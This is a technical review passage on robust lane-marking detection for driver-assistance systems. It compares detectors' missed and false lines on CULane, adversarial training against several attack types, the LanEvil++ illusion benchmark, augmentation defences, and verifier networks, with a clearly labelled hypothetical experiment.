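Programs that repaint part of a picture can also add or omit lane markings by mistake. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (2025) selected 2,200 CULane frames with clear markings and used image generators to fill in a masked part of the road. One generator often painted markings that didn't belong there, despite instructions to avoid them. In another case it painted a smooth shadow where markings should have been. If the labels don't change, these images train the detector on both added and missing markings, in uncontrolled proportions.

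### Roads without paint and crossroads without lines

CULane's test set allows a rough comparison of missed lines and false ones. In its "no line" category, annotators drew the lane lines even though no paint is visible. Its "crossroad" category has no lane lines, so researchers report only the number of false lines there. Both categories can show bare asphalt, and the detector has to tell from the surroundings whether to continue a line across it. The stickers misled the Tesla at such a place.

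The table includes only results that researchers reported for networks they trained themselves, because copied figures are sometimes wrong. For example, *DiffusionLane* (Zhou and Shao, 2025) lists 1,900 false lines at crossroads for SCNN, but the original figure is 1,990. Honda and Uchida retrained LaneATT, the anchor detector from *Keep your Eyes on the Lane*.

| Detector | Reported by | Total F1 | "No line" F1 | False lines at crossroads |
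|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network without SCNN | Pan and colleagues, 2017 | 63.2 | 34.0 | 2,060 |
| SCNN | Pan and colleagues, 2017 | 71.6 | 43.4 | 1,990 |
| CLRNet | Zheng and colleagues, 2022 | 80.47 | 54.58 | 1,155 |
| LaneATT, trained again | Honda and Uchida, 2023 | 77.51 | 50.96 | 1,054 |
| CLRerNet | Honda and Uchida, 2023 | 81.12 | 56.27 | 1,161 |
| CLRerNet, trained longer | Honda and Uchida, 2023 | 81.43 | 57.31 | 1,540 |
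| DiffusionLane | Zhou and Shao, 2025 | 81.32 | 56.45 | 1,133 |
| GFSR | *GFSR*, 2026 | 81.46 | 55.39 | 880 |

From SCNN to GFSR, the "no line" score rose by 12 points and false lines at crossroads fell by more than half. Better detectors improved on both measures, as expected if the scores for real and false lines moved further apart. But the last four detectors in the table have nearly the same total F1, and among them the one with the best "no line" score has the most false lines at crossroads, and the one with the worst has the fewest. This is consistent with a trade-off between the two measures among equally good detectors, although four detectors are too few to establish one.

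GFSR has the highest total F1 in the table, and its developers claim the best result so far. But it beats the longer-trained CLRerNet of 2023 by only 0.03 points, and CLRerNet's score typically varied by 0.14 between training runs. Roads without paint remain difficult. The detector with the best "no line" score reaches 57.31 percent on those frames, compared with 94.36 percent on ordinary ones.

The "no line" score is itself an F1, so a higher score could come from fewer false lines rather than from better inference.

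The detectors also differ in their decision thresholds, which researchers usually choose for the highest total F1. A short calculation shows what this choice implies. F1 equals twice the number of correct lines, divided by the number of reported lines plus the number of real ones. Reporting one more candidate that is correct with probability $p$ adds $2p$ on average to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom. It therefore raises F1 if

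$$p>\frac{F_1}{2}$$

A detector with an F1 of 81 percent maximizes that score by reporting every line that is at least 40.5 percent likely to be real. Honda and Uchida's threshold of 0.39 for CULane is close to this, and they found 0.44 best on a dataset of curved roads, where their F1 was 86.5 percent. Zhou and Shao use 0.4. These detectors' scores aren't accurate probabilities, so the agreement may be partly luck. Under the rule from the previous section, a threshold of 0.4 is right if a missed line is one and a half times as harmful as a false one. Nobody chose that ratio for safety reasons, and a detector tuned for the benchmark will report more doubtful lines than one tuned to treat both errors as equally harmful.

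A detector that reports few false lines at crossroads has learned to ignore what junctions ordinarily look like. Crossroads are not designed to fool it, however, and a sticker optimised to do so may still succeed.

### Changing one thing at a time

Several papers change one part of a detector and report both CULane columns, which removes many of the differences between designs.

| Starting point | Change | "No line" F1 | False lines at crossroads |
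|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' basic network | SCNN layers | 34.0 → 43.4 | 2,060 → 1,990 |
| Pan and colleagues' basic network | Learned smoothing of the output | 34.0 → 37.2 | 2,060 → 1,837 |
| Pan and colleagues' basic network | Recurrent layers | 34.0 → 34.5 | 2,060 → 2,296 |
| Pan and colleagues' basic network | Smoothing based on similar appearance | 34.0 → 31.9 | 2,060 → 2,253 |
| LaneATT | New overlap measure in training | 50.96 → 52.01 | 1,054 → 974 |
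| CLRNet, trained again | New overlap measure in training | 56.02 → 56.27 | 1,184 → 1,161 |
| CLRerNet | Longer training with averaged weights | 56.27 → 57.31 | 1,161 → 1,540 |
| CLRerNet | GFSR's changes | 56.27 → 55.39 | 1,161 → 880 |

The first four rows cover methods of spreading information across the image. SCNN and learned smoothing improved both columns. Recurrent layers brought a small gain on roads without paint but 11 percent more false lines at crossroads, and smoothing by appearance made both worse. Pan and colleagues explain that last result by saying that lane lines are too faint for this method to distinguish from the background. SCNN's large gain on unpainted roads came with slightly fewer false lines at crossroads, so using more context doesn't by itself make a detector report more of them.

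The next two rows come from Honda and Uchida, who changed how training decides which candidates count as correct. Their overlap measure accounts for a line's tilt, so the scores reflect more accurately how well each candidate fits. This improved both columns a little. Each figure is an average over five trained networks, but the paper doesn't give the spread for these two categories, and a difference of 23 false lines may be chance. In Zhou and Shao's results, the crossroad count ranged from 1,054 to 1,233 depending only on the backbone, the general image network underneath the detector.

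The rise from 1,161 to 1,540 false lines at crossroads is too large to dismiss in this way. Honda and Uchida trained the same CLRerNet for 60 epochs instead of 15, kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights over time. The resulting detector did better on roads without paint, on curves and in total F1, but it reported more false lines at crossroads. They had not added broken or hidden lines to the training data, so a detector can start reporting more lines for reasons unrelated to Tencent Keen Security Lab's conjecture about Tesla.

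GFSR moved CLRerNet in the opposite direction. Its developers combined the score for whether a line exists with an estimate of how well the candidate fits, and added a step that corrects the line's shape point by point. *GFSR* lists results for five backbones that both detectors used:

| Backbone | Change in "no line" F1 | Change in false lines at crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −1.41 | −13% |
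| ResNet-34 | −0.08 | −4% |
| ResNet-50 | −1.18 | −21% |
| ResNet-101 | +0.01 | −6% |
| DLA-34 | −0.88 | −24% |

The "no line" score fell by about a point where the number of false lines dropped sharply, and hardly changed where it dropped only slightly. This pattern is consistent with the detector having become stricter. On an unpainted road, the network has little evidence for judging how well a candidate fits, so the combined score may reject real lines along with false ones. But greater strictness doesn't explain why GFSR's DLA-34 version found more of the real lines on the dataset of curved roads, where recall rose from 81.83 to 82.83 percent while precision stayed at 91.7 percent.

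Results on other datasets also suggest that a detector can produce fewer false lines without missing more real ones. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) reports that new features and a new scoring method reduced false lines on TuSimple from 2.83 to 2.41 percent and raised F1 from 97.31 to 97.49. These figures imply that the share of missed lines stayed at about 2.6 percent. But TuSimple's highways have clear markings, so the result does not apply to worn or fabricated lines.

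Carlane tests detectors on roads unlike those in their training data. On one part of it, Zhou and Shao's detector had a false-line rate of 26.1 percent and a missed-line rate of 15.8 percent, compared with 32.3 and 20.3 percent for CLRNet. But a misplaced line counts as both a false line and a missed line, so better positioning alone could have lowered both rates.

It is unclear whether longer training made CLRerNet worse at recognising crossroads or only more likely to report lines. Raising the longer-trained network's threshold until it again reported 1,161 false lines at crossroads would help to separate the two. If its "no line" score then stayed above 56.27, longer training would have improved the detector on these two categories, but if the score fell back to that level, it would only have exchanged one kind of error for the other.

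## Training against false lines, and against both at once

Engineers can train a detector to reject stripes that only look like lane lines by adding *hard negatives*, which are examples of such stripes labeled "no line". Training on worn and hidden lines doesn't teach a detector to do this. Engineers could also train on erased and fabricated lines together, but no published experiment seems to have done this with a lane detector and counted missed and false lines separately. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers trained against several attacks and from LanEvil++, a benchmark of natural conditions that imitate or hide lane lines.

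### How hard negatives change a network

Most of a road picture is asphalt, sky and roadside that no detector would mistake for a line, and the network learns little from it. Suppose the network computes a score $u$ for a candidate line and turns it into a probability $q=1/(1+e^{-u})$. If the label is "no line", the usual cross-entropy loss and its slope are

$$L=-\ln(1-q)\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=q$$

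The slope equals $q$ and determines how hard training pushes the score down. A tar seam with a $q$ of 0.8 gets 80 times the push of a strip of bare asphalt with a $q$ of 0.01, so a few well-chosen look-alikes can change a network a lot. CULane already contains some, because Pan and colleagues left clearly painted lines beyond a barrier unlabelled.

A worn lane line may look just like a hard negative. If the network can't tell them apart, it minimizes its loss by giving them all the same probability, equal to the fraction that are real lane lines. Suppose a training set contains 300 faint lane lines and 100 other faint stripes that look the same. The best output is then 0.75. If engineers add 500 more of the other stripes, the best output falls to 0.33, which is below the threshold of 0.4 that some detectors use, so a detector with that threshold misses all 300 lane lines. If they add 500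 worn lane lines instead, the best output rises to 0.89, and the detector gives the 100 false lines that higher probability too. Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected this trade-off in the Tesla. It disappears only if the network finds some difference between the two groups, such as their distance from the curb.

A fixed collection of hard negatives also covers only the stripes that someone thought to include. Adversarial training could keep producing new ones by searching for the stripe that the current network scores highest and training the network to ignore it. The usual form, however, searches for small changes spread over the pixels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, trained two lane detectors in this usual way and tested them on pictures with shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic. The detectors' accuracy was 1.45 percent lower than after ordinary training. Small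 pixel changes neither add nor remove a stripe, so they were probably the wrong kind of training example.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

To train on erasures and fabrications together, engineers have to decide how to combine the two losses. Let $E$ be the set of erasures and $F$ the set of fabricated markings that training should cover. For a picture $x$ with correct lines $y$, the greatest loss that each set can cause is

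$$L_E=\max_{\delta\in E}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\qquad L_F=\max_{\delta\in F}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to combine such losses for image classifiers. Applied to lanes, they are

$$\text{average: }\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\left(L_E+L_F\right)\right]\qquad \text{worst case: }\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(L_E,L_F\right)\right]$$

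Training on the average loss uses both an erased and a fabricated version of every picture. Worst-case training uses only the version with the higher loss, so if the erased version has a loss of 2.0 and the fabricated version has a loss of 0.5, the fabricated version doesn't affect that training step.

This makes the scale of the loss important for lane detectors. A false line lies entirely on pixels whose correct label is background, and Pan and colleagues give such pixels a weight of 0.4. A false line with a loss of 3 per pixel would then count as 1.2, so worst-case training would select a missed line with a loss of 2 instead, even though the false line is the more confident error. With these weights, worst-case training might rarely include fabrications. Average training would also give them too little weight, but would always include them.

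The two methods also target different error rates. Suppose erasure fools one network on 10 percent of pictures and fabrication fools it on 40 percent, while each fools a second network on 28 percent. The first network has the lower average error rate, 25 percent against 28. An attacker who can choose the better attack for each picture fools the first network on 40 to 50 percent of pictures and the second on 28 to 56 percent, depending on how many pictures are vulnerable to both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found a large overlap in their experiments, where most pictures resisted either every attack or none.

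### Classifiers trained against several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for some pairs of attacks, no training can succeed. In their mathematical model, the correct class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the classifier sees one strong feature and many weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\alpha y}{\sqrt d},\,1\right)$$

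For example, with $p_0=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, each weak feature leans towards the correct class by only 0.02, but together they are very informative. One attacker may shift every feature by 0.04. Another may change the features by 2 in total, which is enough to reverse the strong feature.

| The classifier relies on | No attack | Small shift of every feature | One large change |
|---|---|---|---|
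| The strong feature | 95% correct | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

In both rows, the average error under the two attacks is slightly above 50 percent. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can achieve an average error below 50 percent, the error rate of guessing. The small shift makes the weak features of a $+1$ example look like those of a $-1$ example, and the large change gives a $-1$ example the strong feature of a $+1$ example. The altered examples are then statistically identical but have opposite labels.

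Erasing and fabricating lane lines don't fit this pattern because both attack the same feature, the paint. A detector that also uses the curb and the traffic has evidence that neither attack changes. The proof more closely matches a pair in which one attack targets the paint and the other targets the surroundings, such as the board or flashlight that Lou and colleagues used to hide a turn. A detector that relies on the surroundings to withstand stickers becomes easier to mislead by hiding those surroundings.

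Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. On CIFAR10, one attack could change every pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. Another had a limit only on the total change, so it could alter a few pixels a lot. Networks trained against only one attack and tested on that same attack classified 71.0 percent of pictures correctly for the first and 66.2 percent for the second. A single network that matched both results would classify at most 66.2 percent correctly when the attacker could choose either method. The best network trained against both reached 61.1 percent.

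Training against one attack sometimes helped with the other, but unequally. The network trained against attacks that limited the total change was still right 53.4 percent of the time when every pixel could change. The network trained against changes to every pixel was right only about 19 percent of the time when the total change was limited. Likewise, training a lane detector on either erased or fabricated markings might help against the other kind without the reverse being true.

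The jointly trained networks classified every training example correctly, even under attack, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that they memorised examples because they failed to learn features that withstood both attacks. But at least one of the failures was avoidable. When the second attack rotated and shifted a picture, it left black pixels at the edges. A simple rule that detected these pixels and sent the picture to the right specialist network would have achieved the best possible average, but joint training didn't produce anything equivalent.

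On MNIST, training a network against three kinds of pixel change at once made it seem robust, but it was right only about half the time against stronger attacks. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a cutoff. Small changes to a dark pixel therefore did not affect the loss, so projected gradient descent had no gradient to follow. Larger changes still caused errors, and attacks that search by trial and error, without gradients, found them. Jing and colleagues used this kind of search when they attacked the Tesla, so a lane detector that resists only stickers designed using gradients might still be vulnerable to their method.

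#### A better search during training

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that part of the problem lies in how training looks for the worst change. Both of Tramèr and Boneh's methods run a separate search for each type of attack. Maini and colleagues instead compare the types at every step of a single search:

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big)\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}),y\big)$$

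Here $v_p$ is the step of type $p$ that raises the loss fastest, and $P_p$ brings the result back within the limit for that type. The method, called multi steepest descent, keeps whichever step causes the greatest loss and continues from there. A version for lanes would compare the most damaging further erasure with the most damaging further stripe at each step.

They trained the same network design in six ways on CIFAR10, allowing larger changes than Tramèr and Boneh had. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network classified correctly.

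| Training against | No attack | Change per pixel limited | Sum of squared changes limited | Total change limited | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited change per pixel | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Limited sum of squares | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Limited total change | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, worst-case loss | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
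| All three, average loss | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

A better search raised the score against the worst of the three attacks from 40.6 to 47.0 percent. The resulting network scored only 2.7 points below the one trained solely against changes to every pixel, and it beat the other two specialized networks on the attacks they were trained against. So if a first attempt at training a lane detector on both erasures and fabrications made it worse at handling each, the cause could be the training method rather than a basic conflict between the two goals.

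The results on MNIST were less encouraging. Multi steepest descent was again the best joint method, at 58.4 percent, but its network classified only 62.7 percent of digits correctly when every pixel could change, compared with 90.3 percent for the specialist. The simpler methods also switched order, with worst-case training at 42.1 percent and average training at 34.9. Both depended heavily on their settings, so a single run is little evidence of what either can achieve. Worst-case training exceeded 40 percent in only a tenth of the configurations that Maini and colleagues tried.

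*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes a variant of multi-attack training that picks one type of attack at random each time, which takes less computation than running every search on every picture. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) extends training against several attacks to video classifiers, which is relevant to lane detection because a car's camera also records a sequence of frames.

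All of these attacks make a classifier choose the wrong label. Object detectors are more like lane detectors, because they can miss something real or report something that isn't there. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) demonstrates a "hiding attack" and an "appearing attack", with success rates of up to 92.4 percent at distances of 1 to 25 metres. *DetectorGuard* (2021) offers a provable defence, but only against patches that hide objects. Neither paper trains a detector against one of these attacks and tests it on the other, which would be the closest equivalent to the question about lanes.

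### Natural illusions in LanEvil++

The attacks on classifiers are optimised and artificial. In LanEvil++, published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues test lane detectors on 14 natural conditions that they call environmental illusions. They built 94 road scenes in the CARLA simulator and changed one condition at a time, at five levels of severity. The training set has 40,000 pictures without illusions. The test set has 50,292 pictures, of which 36,041 have an illusion and 14,251 show the same scenes without one.

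The table shows how many percentage points seven detectors lost on average compared with the unaltered scenes, with each detector given equal weight. All seven were trained only on pictures without illusions.

| Category | Illusions | Main effect on lane lines | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tire marks, guard rails | Imitates them | 2.6 | 3.9 |
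| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | Hides them | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, rails, wires | Imitates them | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | Hides them | 6.9 | 13.4 |

The division between effects that imitate lane lines and effects that hide them is only approximate. Sunlight between the bars of a railing can cast bright lines on the road, which *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* exploits, but a shadow can also make real paint harder to see. Streetlight reflections hide paint, but they can also resemble lane lines because they are white or yellow.

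Zhang and colleagues call shadows the most disruptive illusion. Shadows do lower accuracy the most, by 7.20 points, but reflections lower F1 slightly more. The two measures differ because accuracy here is the share of points on real lines that the detector places correctly, so an extra line on a shadow doesn't lower it if the detector still finds the real lines. The 7.20-point drop must come from real lines that the detectors missed or misplaced, even though shadows are supposed to mislead detectors mainly by looking like lines. Perhaps a detector moves its line from the paint to the shadow, or the shadow hides the paint.

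F1 counts extra lines, but the main results don't count false and missed lines separately, so they don't show which error each illusion caused. They also don't suggest that imitation is generally harder for detectors than hiding. The two imitating categories lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points and F1 by 8.4, while the two hiding categories lowered them by 5.0 and 10.3. This comparison depends on how severe the designers made each illusion. The average loss of F1 was 6.94 points at the mildest level and 33.89 at the most severe.

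#### Differences between detectors

Detectors that started with higher scores tended to lose more points but a smaller share of their score. With the four categories weighted equally, CLRNet's F1 fell 10.0 points from 83.9, or about an eighth, while the row-wise detector of Qin and colleagues fell 7.0 points from 30.9, or more than a fifth. The keypoint detector of Wang and colleagues lost the most points, falling 12.3 from 84.3. The paper's overall averages aren't quite comparable between detectors, because those for LaneFormer, an anchor detector, weight the four categories equally and those for the five older detectors don't.

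Zhang and colleagues also put two illusions into the same scene and tested the keypoint detector on 100 pictures for each pair. Its accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 points. Pairs that combined imitation with hiding lowered accuracy about as much as pairs of the same kind. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, by contrast, mixing two attacks could reduce accuracy more than choosing the more effective one. On MNIST, their jointly trained network was right 83.8 percent of the time against either rotation or pixel noise, but only 62.6 percent of the time against a combination of weaker versions of both. An attacker who erased one line and painted another nearby could design the two changes to work together, unlike natural illusions, so joint training should probably include such combinations.

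These results all come from a simulator, but the 2024 study also used 1,400 photographs of real roads with illusions. On those photographs, a LaneATT detector trained on TuSimple lost 7.5 points of accuracy to road damage, 8.6 to obstruction, 12.8 to reflections and 13.6 to shadows. The four types rank in the same order as in the simulator, but every loss is larger. The comparison photographs showed similar real scenes rather than the same scenes without the illusion, so other differences may have contributed.

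#### Vision-language models

LanEvil++ also tests four vision-language models, which answer written questions about camera images. ChatGPT rated how well their answers matched the expected ones. In the results table, obstruction lowered this score by an average of 3.3 points (the text gives 3.51), reflections by 2.9, road damage by 1.2 and shadows by 0.6. In this test, illusions that hide lines lowered the score far more than those that imitate them.

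These scores aren't comparable with accuracy or F1, since many of the questions concern other traffic, the weather or what the car should do next. Both versions of a scene also share the same questions and expected answers, so some answers may be wrong for an altered version that adds cars and pedestrians. This could explain part of the loss from obstruction.

#### From detection to driving

In closed-loop tests, Zhang and colleagues ran OpenPilot in eight of the simulated scenes, five times each. The car started 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They counted an illusion as successful if the car moved 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, which is Sato and colleagues' criterion for local roads. With road damage, the car moved that far in 92.31 percent of frames, and in one scene with tire marks it hit a wall. The paper gives no matching figure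 for OpenPilot on clean roads, but for LMDrive, a driving system based on a vision-language model, the success rate was 77.5 percent with illusions and 11.25 percent without.

They also drove two small vehicles around a model road, using overhead lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. A vehicle steered by LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A vehicle steered by vision-language models completed 23 of 40 without illusions and 4 of 40 with them.

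When the researchers looked at individual failures under these two illusions, they found that shadows had partly hidden the real lane boundaries and that LaneATT had then misjudged the centre of the lane. This is consistent with the accuracy figures, although both illusions belong to the imitating categories, which might be expected to produce false lines. A training method that only teaches a detector to reject stripes might therefore not solve the problem with shadows.

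### Moving the regions that mislead a detector

The 2024 study's defence, attention area mixing (AAM), automatically finds parts of pictures that mislead the detector. It first selects "hard examples", meaning whole pictures on which the detector scores below average. For each one, it computes an attention map that shows which parts influenced the detector most. It then cuts out the regions that had a strong influence but barely overlap a real line, and pastes one at random into each training picture.

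If such a pasted region contains a crack or curb that looks like a line, and the labels stay the same, it works as a hard negative. The training images contain none of the benchmark's illusions, so the regions presumably show ordinary parts of the road and its surroundings that had interfered with detection.

The 2026 version, AAM++, also pastes regions that the detector neglected. It places regions with a strong influence where the detector pays little attention in another picture, and neglected regions where it pays a lot of attention. A neglected region may therefore cover a lane line, since the detector normally pays most attention to the lines. If the label remains, the detector has to infer the line from the rest of the scene. AAM++ may thus train the detector on both false and hidden lines, although Zhang and colleagues don't describe it in these terms.

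It is not entirely clear what the neglected regions contain. The published formula selects both types of region by the same test, that they barely overlap a real line. Taken literally, this would pick background that the detector was right to ignore, instead of the overlooked real lines one would expect. Pasting such background over a line would still erase it well, but would not teach the network to notice overlooked lines.

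Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on LaneATT and on Qin and colleagues' row-wise detector. The table shows how each method changed accuracy under illusions compared with ordinary training.

| Method | Change in the training pictures | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AAM (2024) | Pastes in regions that wrongly attracted attention | +3.76% |
| AAM++ (2026) | Also pastes in neglected regions | +4.23% |
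| Five common methods (average) | Adversarial noise, blank squares (cutout), pasted objects (copy-paste), colour changes, blends of two pictures (MixUp) | +1.24% |

The common methods helped much less because Cutout, the closest of them to training on hidden lines, seldom hides one, and copy-paste adds objects that don't have to look like lines. AAM chooses its pieces based on the detector's own mistakes, which may explain its advantage.

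The average of 1.24 percent probably doesn't include adversarial training, even though the 2026 paper lists it among the methods. Zhang and colleagues reported the same average in 2024, along with a loss of 1.45 percent from adversarial training. If that loss were part of the average, the other four methods would need an average gain of 1.91 percent, but most gains in the paper are below 1.5 percent.

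Adding the neglected regions improved the result by only 0.47 points, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Accuracy ignores extra lines, so AAM++'s gain must come from real lines that the detector recovered or placed better, and the number of false lines could have risen or fallen. A defence that works partly through hard negatives should also be judged on false lines.

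The tests of AAM++'s settings add to the uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues varied those settings, LaneATT's accuracy stayed between 89.0 and 89.8 percent, but in their main results it reached only 78.85 percent on pictures without illusions. A gain of about four points is too small to explain the difference, so the tests of the settings must have used other pictures or a different version of the detector.

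### One detector, trained four ways

Engineers could test whether the two kinds of robustness conflict in lane detection by training the same detector design in four ways: with no altered pictures, with erased lines only, with fabricated lines only, and with both. Everything else would stay the same, including the original pictures and the length of training. The three versions trained on altered pictures would use the same total number of them, so the version trained on both would get half as many of each kind as the versions trained on only one.

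The labels would stay the same under every alteration. To keep the model from learning shortcuts, the engineers would also cover patches of bare road and include real lines as faint and short as the fabricated ones. LanEvil++ would be a useful starting point, because its scenes can be edited to show the same stretch of road with its line intact, with the line erased, and with a false stripe beside it.

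After training, the engineers would set each version's threshold to give the same rate of false lines on ordinary roads. They would then count the erased lines that it missed and the fabricated ones that it reported. The table gives invented results for two possible outcomes:

| Training | Outcome 1: erased lines missed | Outcome 1: fabricated lines reported | Outcome 2: erased lines missed | Outcome 2: fabricated lines reported |
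|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Erasures | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Fabrications | 60% | 9% | 40% | 9% |
| Both | 40% | 20% | 20% | 9% |

In outcome 1, every version lies on the same ROC curve, so training can reduce one error only by increasing the other. In outcome 2, each kind of training reduces its own error without increasing the other, and joint training reduces both. Real results would probably fall somewhere in between.

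The row for erasures would test the conjecture about Tesla's training data by showing whether training on broken lines alone makes a detector report more fabricated ones. The row for fabrications would test the remedy that Jing and colleagues proposed and show how many more worn lines the detector misses as a result. The last row would show whether joint training does worse than the two specialized detectors, as it did in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, and by how much. If it did worse, the engineers would have to try more than one way of combining the losses before concluding that the task itself was the cause.

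Testers would have to optimise new attacks against each trained network, since stickers optimised against one version may not fool another. The attacks should include trial-and-error searches as well as gradient methods, in case training has hidden the gradient without removing the weakness. Testing on lawfully repainted roads would also show whether a network had only learned where lines usually are.

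The experiment would also need many different roads. Detecting a difference between error rates of 20 and 22 percent with reasonable certainty would require about 6,300 independent test lines for each version. LanEvil++ has far more pictures than that, but they come from 94 scenes, each filmed as a run of consecutive frames, and neighbouring frames tend to produce the same errors. Repeating the training several times for each version would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

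## Checking detected lines with a second model or other evidence

Engineers can also leave the detector unchanged and add lane verification, which checks the lines it reports. A step that can only reject lines may reduce false lines but can't recover missed ones. It may also reject real lines, especially if it relies on the same paint as the detector. Evidence that doesn't depend on paint can reduce both false and missed lines, though each kind of evidence has different failure modes.

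### Dropping short or irregular lines

Jayasinghe, Anhettigama and colleagues (2021), in *SwiftLane*, describe a fast row-wise detector with two simple filters. The network looks for each line on 36 rows of the image and picks one of 150 cells per row, or none. The software drops any line found on fewer than 12 rows. It also drops lines whose points stray too far from a straight line, which it measures with the Pearson correlation

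$$r=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{s_x\,s_y}$$

where $x$ is the row and $y$ the cell of each point, cov is their covariance (a measure of how far they change together), and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are their standard deviations. A perfectly straight, slanted line has a correlation of 1 or −1, and the filter requires at least 0.995 in size.

On CULane, the length filter raised F1 from 71.25 to 72.76 percent, and the straightness filter raised it further to 73.90. The finished detector reported 1,096 false lines at crossroads, compared with 1,743 and 2,037 for two versions of Qin and colleagues' detector. It also did better on roads without visible paint. But its network differs from theirs, and the paper doesn't give these two results without the filters.

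Jayasinghe and colleagues don't count the real lines that the filters dropped. Dropping lines raises F1 whenever the share of real lines among them is less than half the current F1. That threshold is about 36 percent here, so the score could have risen even if three in ten of the dropped lines were real.

Among real lines, a length filter is most likely to reject worn ones. If the network detects a line only where some paint survives, the detection may cover too few image rows to pass. Because of perspective, the lowest rows cover just a few metres of road, while the highest cover most of the distance. A short sticker near the car can therefore pass the filter when a much longer stretch of real line further ahead does not.

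The straightness filter is also stricter with short lines. If a perfectly straight line moves sideways by half a cell per row, its detected points form small steps because the network outputs only whole cells. Over all 36 rows, the correlation is 0.999, and the line passes. Over 12 rows, the correlation is 0.990, and the filter drops the line. A long, straight sticker, the kind that worked best on the Tesla, would pass both filters.

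Sato and colleagues tested five methods that clean up the image before detection, including compression and blur. All five made the dirty-road patch less effective at some settings, but at those settings the car also left its lane in some drives without an attack. At settings that never harmed normal driving, the attack still succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time.

### A second network that inspects each line

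Xu and colleagues replace fixed rules with a small neural network, the verifier. The detector has already located the line, so the verifier only has to decide whether it is real. It prepares each line in three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve, a polynomial of degree three, to the reported points.
2. At each pixel along the curve, cut out a short row of pixels that runs across it.
3. Turn these rows level and stack them into a strip of 128 by 40 pixels.

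When the detector reports a line correctly, the painted line appears in this strip as a straight stripe down the middle, however much the road bends. If the reported line leaves the paint, the paint drifts out of the strip.

For training, the researchers cut real strips along the correct lines in TuSimple. For fakes, they drew curves that start on a real line and drift away from it with distance. They could generate any number of fakes, so they used focal loss, which stops easy examples from dominating the training:

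$$L=-(1-q)^{\gamma}\ln q$$

Here $q$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. With $\gamma=2$, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.25 for an example at $q=0.5$ but only 0.01 at $q=0.9$.

They also used adversarial training and gave extra weight to fakes that the verifier accepted. Such weighting can just make a network classify more lines as fake, much as Pan and colleagues' weights biased theirs towards reporting lines. But the researchers set the threshold afterwards so that the verifier rejected 5 percent of real lines in a validation set, which would cancel a uniform shift in its scores. The weighting therefore helps only if the network learns to tell fakes from real lines better, and they don't report results without the weighting.

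#### What the verifier gives up

In the paper, a "false positive" is a real lane line that the verifier rejects, and a "false negative" is a fake that it accepts. The table avoids both terms because they are reversed for the car, where a rejected real line is a false negative and an accepted fake is a false positive. The adaptive attacks target the verifier as well as the detector.

| Real lines rejected | Fakes accepted: small changes to every pixel, nonadaptive | Small changes to every pixel, adaptive | Patch of fixed size, adaptive | Patch that shrinks with distance, adaptive |
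|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Against the adaptive attack on every pixel, raising the share of real lines rejected from 1 to 2 percent stops another 28.6 percent of fakes, while raising it from 5 to 10 percent stops only another 3.4 percent. At the lowest rejection rates, the verifier stops fewer fakes than the earlier model with two equal bell curves would predict from the rest of the column. About one real line in a hundred gets a verifier score as bad as that of a typical adaptive fake.

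The paper doesn't specify which real lines the verifier rejected. TuSimple shows mostly clear motorway markings, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how the verifier handles worn ones. If one line in twenty were worn, a loss of 5 percent could mean that the verifier had rejected every worn line and no clear ones.

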